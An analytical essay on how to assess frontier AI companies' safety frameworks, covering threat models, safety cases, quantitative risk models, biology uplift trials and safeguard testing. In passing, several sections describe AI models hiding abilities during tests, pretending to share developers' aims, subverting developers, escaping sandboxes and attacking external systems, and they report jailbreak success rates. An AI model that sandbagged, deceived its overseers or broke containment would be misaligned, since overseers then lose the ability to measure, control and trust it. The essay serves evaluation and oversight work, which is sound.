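The threat model assumes that the company has thought of the routes to harm that account for most of the risk, so it fails if a serious one is missing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people would therefore cross no threshold in that framework, although the company's Frontier Governance Framework does cover harmful manipulation. The risk researcher Andrew Maynard uses differences between safety and compliance frameworks to study how companies choose which risks to prioritise in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in Future of Being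 Human. A document's scope can also leave a gap. OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model would seem to fall outside it.

The threshold rests on the assumption that any model below it is safe enough without extra safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, points out that an ability of little concern alone may be dangerous in combination with another. For example, a model might give novices slightly too little help with biology to reach the threshold, but also be able to deal with laboratories and suppliers on their behalf. It would stay below every threshold and might still get an attacker further than a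 model that crossed the biology threshold.

An evaluation has to show everything a model can do, early enough for the company to act on the result. All three policies in an early comparison by METR provided for evaluations of a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and afterwards. A model may still do worse in the test than in use, because the testers gave it poor tools or because it recognised the test and held back. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a model may use strategies that no human would, so testers who compare it with a human attacker could underestimate it.

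The safeguard has to withstand real attackers, who may be more skilled or more patient than the company's testers. Attackers may also bypass it. For example, a filter on the company's servers does nothing once someone has stolen the model's weights. OpenAI learned a similar lesson in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) to contain highly capable models.

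The remaining assumption is that somebody has estimated the residual risk, but often nobody has. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also from SaferAI, object that a company that measures only capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk or show that the reduction is sufficient. Such a company could do everything else well and still have no estimate of residual risk to compare with its tolerance.

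### If-then commitments

The simplest way to write out the chain is as an if-then commitment: if a model reaches some level of ability, the company will apply some safeguard. This rule becomes a causal story once the company adds its reasons. Birch, the invented company with the virology exam, could write: "If a model scores above 80 per cent, we will switch on our filter, because a model that scores lower is no use to a novice, and because nobody can get dangerous help through the filter." Outsiders can then check these reasons. A biologist could test whether novices really gain nothing from a model that scores 79 per cent. The second reason is false, because Birch's filter lets some dangerous help through.

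A recent proposal shows how hard the "if" part can be. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceed a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

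Perplexity is only indirectly related to harm, so the company would need to explain why danger begins at one value and not another. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity changing, and the rule would never take effect. The "then" part has a clearer rationale. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what the models do, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

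### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning in more detail, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to AI developers as one way to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

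The main parts are claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Birch's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Birch's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter on, the model gives novices no useful help towards a biological weapon. |
| Argument | A novice who wants such help has to name a pathogen, and the filter blocks questions that name one. |
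| Evidence | In 10,000 test questions that named a listed pathogen, the filter blocked every one. |
| Defeater | A novice can describe a pathogen without naming it. |

The evidence here is sound, but the claim is false. The argument wrongly assumes that a novice has to name the pathogen. If Birch had put the test result directly under the claim, a reader could easily have missed that assumption. Feakins and colleagues found that a published safety case template had no argument between its evidence and its claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

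A developer who finds a defeater can refute it, change the system or the argument, or acknowledge that it remains unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this for a company called RobotCorp, with a table that sorts the defeaters by the part of the case they threaten. RobotCorp's case includes an inability argument, that the AI isn't capable of causing the harm, and a control argument, that oversight would prevent the harm even if the AI were capable of it. Many of the defeaters would be fatal to the inability argument on its own, but they do less damage to the whole case because it relies mostly on control. According to the paper, there are good grounds for dropping the inability argument. That would be useful to learn before release, though without the inability argument, any flaw in the oversight would matter more.

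Some of RobotCorp's defeaters remain open. The paper reasonably warns against taking this as evidence that the case will fail, because a case may have no open doubts only because nobody looked hard for them. But a grader still needs to know how much doubt each defeater leaves, because small doubts add up. If a claim depends on ten others, each 99 per cent certain and independent of the rest, confidence in the whole is about 90 per cent ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$). For 99.9 per cent confidence, each would have to be about 99.99 per cent certain. Murray and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with putting numbers on safety cases, and add that simple methods of combining claims often assume independence without good reason. Without that assumption, confidence in this example could be anywhere from 90 per cent, if the ten doubts never overlap, to 99 per cent, if they all arise from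 the same possible mistake.

### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model follows events in the order they would happen, whereas a safety case follows the logic of an argument. Developers can combine the two by using the model's estimates as evidence in a safety case. To build a risk model, analysts can work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of causes that could produce it (a fault tree), or forwards from an initial event through its possible consequences (an event tree). They then estimate how likely and how severe the events are.

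SaferAI applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each of its models contains the same four factors. In simplified form,

$$R = N \times f \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

where $R$ is the expected economic damage per year, $N$ the number of attackers, $f$ the number of attempts each makes per year, $p_i$ the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have succeeded, and $D$ the damage from a successful attack. With invented numbers, 200 groups that each make five attempts a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success would cost society $20 million a year. If an AI model raised the number of groups, the attempts, the overall success rate and the damage by half each, the cost would rise about fivefold ($1.5^4 \approx 5.1$), to roughly $101 million. A capability evaluation that looked only at the success rate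 would see it go from 2 to 3 per cent.

For each kind of attack, the researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the damage when attackers use little or no AI. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers used an AI system with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and AI models simulating experts made them for the others. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible damages rather than a single figure.

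In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still for a system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI models have improved a lot since the end of 2025, so the second estimate is probably closer to the current risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. It helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

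Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems wise given where the inputs came from. For now, the structure is more useful than the numbers because it connects a test score to an estimate of harm. A company needs that connection to derive its capability thresholds from a risk tolerance, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

Checking such a model against events is difficult. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) names scarce data and rapid change as major problems even for ordinary cybersecurity. Still, if a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays flat, people can at least see that it was wrong. For biological weapons, the methodology paper notes that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is very loose. If attacks occur at a constant average rate,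 thirty years without one rules out only rates above about 0.1 a year, at 95 per cent confidence ($e^{-0.1 \times 30} \approx 0.05$). Confirming a rate below 0.001 a year would take about 3,000 years without an attack, so the evidence has to come from the individual links, for instance from controlled experiments on how much help novices get.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model without safeguards would add 0.05 expected attacks a year, or one every twenty years, and that the company tolerates an added 0.001, or one in a thousand years. All the numbers here are invented. Let $q$ be the chance that the evaluation misses the dangerous ability, and $s$ the share of the added risk that the safeguard removes. If the evaluation misses the ability, the company applies no safeguard and the whole risk remains. If the evaluation catches it, a share $1 - s$ remains. The added risk is therefore

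$$0.05 \times [q + (1-q)(1-s)] = 0.05 \times [1 - s(1-q)]$$

To stay within the tolerance, the company needs $s(1-q) \geq 0.98$. With a perfect evaluation ($q = 0$), the safeguard has to remove at least 98 per cent of the risk. With an imperfect one, it has to do better than that:

| Chance of a miss ($q$) | $s = 98\%$ | $s = 99\%$ | $s = 100\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00100 | 0.00050 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00149 | 0.00100 | 0.00050 |
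| 2% | 0.00198 | 0.00149 | 0.00100 |
| 5% | 0.00345 | 0.00298 | 0.00250 |

If the evaluation misses 5 per cent of dangerous models, the company never switches on the safeguard for those models, so even a perfect safeguard leaves two and a half times the tolerated risk.

Splitting the total by cause shows which step contributes most. With $q = 5\%$ and $s = 98\%$, missed abilities account for 0.0025 of the 0.00345, and leaks in the safeguard for only 0.00095. Improving either step by one percentage point lowers the total by about 0.0005, but the safeguard can improve by only two points, while the evaluation can improve by five. Even a perfect filter would leave the 0.0025 from missed abilities, so a company that spent its whole safety budget on the filter could never meet its tolerance.

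It could, however, apply the safeguard to every model without waiting for the test result. The chance of a miss would then drop out of the formula, and a 98 per cent safeguard would be just enough. OpenAI does something similar when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. But users of harmless models then have to put up with the filter too.

Delay also adds risk. If the evaluation finds the ability a month after release, the unprotected model has already added about $0.05 / 12 \approx 0.004$ expected attacks, more than four years' worth of the tolerated risk.

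Nobody will know $q$ exactly. The expected added risk depends on the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and using the most likely value instead can be badly wrong. Suppose a grader is 90 per cent sure that the evaluation misses 1 per cent of dangerous models, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the test is poor and misses 41 per cent. The average is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.05$, so for this purpose the evaluation is no better than one known to miss 5 per cent. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the test is poor, so the most valuable experiment would be one that checks whether the test works at all.

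### When safeguards fail together

Now suppose that the evaluation is perfect and the company uses two filters, each of which lets through 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both, and the added risk is 0.0005, half of what the company tolerates. If the failures have correlation $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

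A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7 per cent and the added risk to 0.00185, nearly twice the tolerance. Any correlation above about 0.11 puts the added risk over the tolerance, and the company could easily end up with one that high by accident. For instance, if it trained both filters on the same examples, a question in an unusual language might well get past both.

OpenAI's new containment system raises the same issue. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers around the whole cluster. OpenAI says it uses several layers so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. That is a good reason to have them, but a model skilled enough to escape from a sandbox is more likely than most to get past the next barrier. OpenAI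 has teams of its strongest models try to break out. How often they get through every layer in one attempt is a better measure of the risk than how often each layer fails in a separate test.

Whether the evaluation misses a model can also depend on how dangerous the model is. The formula above assumes that missed models are as dangerous as the ones the test catches. They might be less dangerous if the test mostly misses models barely over the threshold, but a model that deliberately hides its abilities may be much more dangerous than average. If missed models would add 0.2 attacks a year instead of 0.05, then $q = 5\%$ and $s = 98\%$ give a total of about 0.011, eleven times the tolerance.

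### Checking a published framework

A grader can apply these ideas to a published framework as follows.

1. Write out one chain for each threat, from the attacker's first step to the harm, and mark where each of the company's measures would interrupt it. If the framework has no measure or explanation at some point where the chain needs one, a link is missing.
2. For each link, write down what would have to be true for it to hold, then look for the company's reasons for believing it. Any claim without a reason is a hidden assumption.
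3. Search for unlisted scenarios by changing one element at a time. Murray and colleagues break scenarios down by actor, target and method of attack. It also helps to vary the stage, since the harm could begin during training or internal use as well as after release.
4. Put rough numbers on the links and vary each one over the range that an informed critic could defend. If the result crosses the tolerance only when one particular number changes, the company most needs evidence about that number.
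5. Check which links depend on the same test, team or AI model, and repeat the calculation on the assumption that they fail together.

OpenAI's rule for AI self-improvement is a good test case. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Reaching High triggers security controls. The causal chain makes sense if the threat is that a rival or hostile state steals the model to speed up its own research, because better security makes theft harder.

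But OpenAI could also use the model to speed up its own research until its staff can no longer properly supervise the results, and security against theft doesn't prevent that. For this threat, the rule depends on faster research inside OpenAI not being dangerous in itself until a model reaches the Critical level. That assumption may be reasonable, but the company should give a reason for it. A grader can find an unsupported assumption like this without any numbers.

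Sensitivity analysis covers only the scenarios somebody has included. If an unlisted route adds 0.002 attacks a year, the total exceeds the tolerance whatever values the grader tries for $q$ and $s$. People who had no part in writing the framework should therefore help search for new scenarios.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is a prominent critic of safety cases. She objects that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once they have enough. She argues that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be dangerous.

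*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) largely accepts the criticism and describes writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might unintentionally choose test tasks that are less likely to bring out the ability. The paper proposes that every safety case include a negative part that systematically searches for defeaters. The defeaters it lists include the possibility that evaluators bias the tasks under pressure.

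Searching for defeaters helps, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson. If the people who search also want to release the model, they may list only the defeaters they can refute. A long table of weak defeaters could make a case look more rigorous than it is. The search is more convincing when outsiders do it, or when the company rewards staff for finding a flaw that stops a release.

Another possible remedy is a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Reviewers would read it alongside the safety case, much as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and industry authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason not to replace safety cases with risk cases, but it is weaker evidence against using a risk case as an additional check.

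Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really describing "paper safety", where a company produces the document to approve a decision it has already made. Safety engineers know this problem well, notably from the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006. The reply correctly describes what a safety case should be, but it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry that companies will use the method badly.

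### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep using safety cases, but they complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. The main omission is the work done before deployment. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire it. Researchers working on AI safety cases have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

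The comparison is a fair criticism of a company that trains a model however it likes and then looks for problems. But AI developers usually can't predict what a model will do from its training process, the way aircraft engineers can calculate how a wing will behave from its design, so they have to rely more on tests even if they document every decision. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems this uncertain.

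Their example starts from the goal that an AI system doesn't lead to catastrophe, then covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each control. This would show a grader more of the causal chain than a release test alone. The example is only an illustration, though, and nobody has yet shown that its controls are sufficient.

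The paper is less convincing on acceptable risk. It notes that if an AI system could wipe out humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite, so even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. It suggests that keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no effort to reduce the risk is grossly disproportionate, and the principle would never allow deployment. The principle can help only once someone puts a finite value on the harm or directly sets a limit on its probability.

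### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI applied the idea to training in September 2026, after several incidents with its own agents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding actions that succeed. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

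The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups technical measures into alignment training, containment and monitoring. For instance, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, and should hide its written reasoning from the automated graders so that training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning. They should also make records of what agents do tamper-proof.

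According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should also review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This last rule is particularly good because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the alert. The vetoes may offer less protection than they appear to, since all the reviewers will read the same document and work for the same company.

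Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that completing the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. That seems right, because a list of good practices lacks the argument that together they keep risk acceptable. He would also like OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. This would help a grader, since blocked attempts show how often the company is depending on its last safeguard. The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning but leave out internal and external deployment, which is the opposite of the gap Feakins and colleagues found in the research.

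By November 2026 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

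- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Apollo should probably start with the claim about detection, because the claims about evaluations and internal use depend on it. If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can check.

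## What can controlled experiments show?

The most direct test of safety frameworks would be to assign them to AI companies at random and count the catastrophes. Nobody appears to have done this, and the results would show very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies follow a good framework that limits each company's chance of a catastrophe to one in 200 per year, and six follow a poor one that limits it to one in 100. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.3 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, and there is a 40 per cent chance that neither group has one. Researchers have run randomised trials of workplace inspections, but there are many more workplaces than AI companies, and injuries are more common than catastrophes.

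Experimenters can test individual links in the causal chain. They can measure uplift, which is how much a model actually helps someone with a dangerous task. They can also check whether evaluation scores predict that uplift, and attack a safeguard to see whether it holds. But no experiment can show that a company has thought of every serious threat.

### A trial of novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to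 have access to AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet alone.

Everyone worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers set goals but provided no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. People in the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

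Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no statistically significant difference.

There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and significant (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). Excluding the others could bias the comparison, because AI access could have influenced who stayed, but each group lost a similar number of people (13 and 12). Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step.

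Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that someone with AI is 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate drop in the chance of success to more than a doubling, though the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little. This analysis uses more of the data than the planned comparison, but it deserves less weight because the researchers did not plan it in advance.

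The study's design gives good reasons to trust its results. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. Such a change could easily bias a result, but they made it before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

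### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to find it. Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. If $p_0$ is the success rate without AI, $p_1$ the rate with it, $\bar{p}$ their average and $n$ the number of people in each group, the power of a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level is roughly

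$$\Phi\left(\frac{p_1 - p_0 - 1.645\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}{\sqrt{[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)]/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which about 75 people per group would detect nine times in ten. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that.

With 77 people per group and a base rate of 6 per cent, the formula gives a power of about 86 per cent if AI raises the success rate to 21 per cent. The team's exact test is stricter when successes are this rare, and its power is about 81 per cent. AI would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from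 6 to 12 per cent would require roughly 300 people per group.

Despite its low power, the trial is very strong evidence against a dramatic effect, moderate evidence against a doubling, and almost no evidence against a modest gain. Suppose the true success rate without AI is 6 per cent. A group of 77 people would then be about 2,000 times less likely to produce exactly four successes if AI raised the rate to 21 per cent than if AI made no difference. The factor is about eight for a rise to 12 per cent, and less than two for a rise to 8.4 per cent (1.4 times the base rate). These factors somewhat overstate the evidence, because the 6 per cent is itself an estimate from a handful of successes.

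### Why other studies found more uplift

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of its model Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

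*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and as one factor in the decision to activate ASL-3. These safeguards are meant to make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons capable of such harm. This standard requires less evidence than showing that the model would help them, and a small trial can provide it.

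In a newer study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices spent up to 13 hours on biology problems at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, and on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is the figure to compare with the 1.42 from the laboratory. The paper's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the "4.16×" claim.

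| | Weapons plan | Computer problems | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Groups of 8–10 | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Time | Up to two days | Up to 13 hours | Eight weeks |
| Outcome | Score against a rubric | Correct answers | Completion of three tasks |
| Effect of AI | "Notable" uplift | About 5% to over 17% | 6.6% to 5.2%, not significant |

Differences between models can't explain much of this, since participants in all three studies could use Claude Opus 4, and those in the two larger studies could also use o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks matter more, because a model can write most of a plan or answer a question directly, but it can't do the physical work in a laboratory. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

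The choice of outcome also affects how easily an experiment can detect a difference. Plans scored with a rubric get credit for every improvement, so even a small group can show a difference. In the laboratory trial, somebody who got much further with AI but failed at the last step counted the same as somebody who never started. This measure is less sensitive but closer to the harm in question, because an incomplete virus can't be used as a weapon.

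Uplift also depends on what people can do without AI. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, everybody received the key scientific paper, and novices with AI did no better than those without it (53 against 58 per cent). Eight weeks with a search engine may have similarly reduced AI's advantage in the laboratory.

Still, poor hands-on skills weren't the only thing that held the AI group back. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, recalls that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached the same conclusion in November 2026 after reading the participants' transcripts. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the result will soon be out of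 date, whereas a lack of manual skill would be a more lasting barrier.

Neither of the larger studies included people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Reassuring results from a trial of beginners are therefore of limited use to a company whose threat model includes a disgruntled graduate student.

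### Do evaluation scores predict real ability?

Companies can't run an eight-week trial for every model, so they mostly rely on quicker tests. These are useful only if the scores help predict what people could do with the model.

A model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps novices. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that o3 had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but access to o3 and its competitors didn't lead significantly more novices to complete the trial's core tasks. Even on computer-based tasks, novices using a model often do worse than the model could alone. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent.

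The format of a test also has a large effect on scores. *LABBench2* (2026) revises a common biology benchmark by replacing multiple choice with open answers and adding tasks that require searching the literature or working with files. Models' accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower than on the original. Neither version involves laboratory work, so the drop doesn't show which score is the better guide to misuse. But a threshold of 80 per cent, for example, would be much harder to reach on the new version.

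Low scores on quick tests can still help rule out danger, but models now beat experts on most of these tests. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined companies' evaluations in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests weren't strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, largely because such tests can reveal only a limited amount. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards, and expected that physical trials would be needed to settle the question.

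One trial can't validate a benchmark, though. To find out how uplift changes with the benchmark score, researchers would need to repeat the trial with models that score differently. Participants in the 2025 trial switched freely between models, so it provides roughly one data point. The METR piece proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies run in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the original version of LABBench2. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap. Finding people to run the trial was harder than funding it, because it took a team of four more than a year.

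### Testing whether a safeguard holds

An experiment on a safeguard needs a definition of failure. Imagine two filters that each let through 1 per cent of dangerous questions. The first fails at random, so an attacker gets an answer to about one question in a hundred and can't easily predict which. The second is far more dangerous because it blocks everything except questions phrased in one particular way, so anyone who discovers that phrasing can get every answer.

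In its plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. One classifier blocks dangerous uses in real time, and a more powerful one later searches for signs of jailbreaks. Testers who count only the answers that get through will miss the benefit of the second classifier, which may let the company catch an attacker after a few successes. The plan also allows some users unrestricted output. Tests of the classifiers don't cover this access, so its safety depends on how well Anthropic chooses those users.

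Developers have published results for prompt injection, in which attackers write inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 became somewhat less successful over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In another study, crowd-sourced testers found more than 60,000 successful attacks. That count depends on how many attempts the testers made, so it isn't a failure rate.

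The number of tries matters greatly. If half of all attackers succeed within ten attempts, and every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, then $1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.5$, which gives $p \approx 0.067$. A company could truthfully report that its safeguards block 93 per cent of attempts, even though half of all attackers would get through within ten tries and seven out of eight within thirty. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each failure. Persistence therefore raises their chances more than this calculation suggests, though some targets may resist every attempt. These tests also cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show how often somebody would get past a specialised filter for biological weapons.

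Zhang and colleagues' study includes a more informal test of safeguards. It reports that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and infers that the safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use. That inference is too strong, because AI annotators looked for mentions of difficulty in what participants wrote, and somebody who never set off a safeguard would have nothing to mention. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a company might be willing to let its model answer. The finding does suggest that safeguards rarely got in the way of novices doing this sort of work, which would be a concern if the same knowledge is useful to an attacker.

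Safeguards in open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to make secure because an attacker can change the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have cheaply reversed several techniques for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving that knowledge out of the training data seems to be harder to undo.

### Rare failures

Many safeguards have to work almost every time, which makes them hard to test. If a safeguard fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, solves

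$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 30,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

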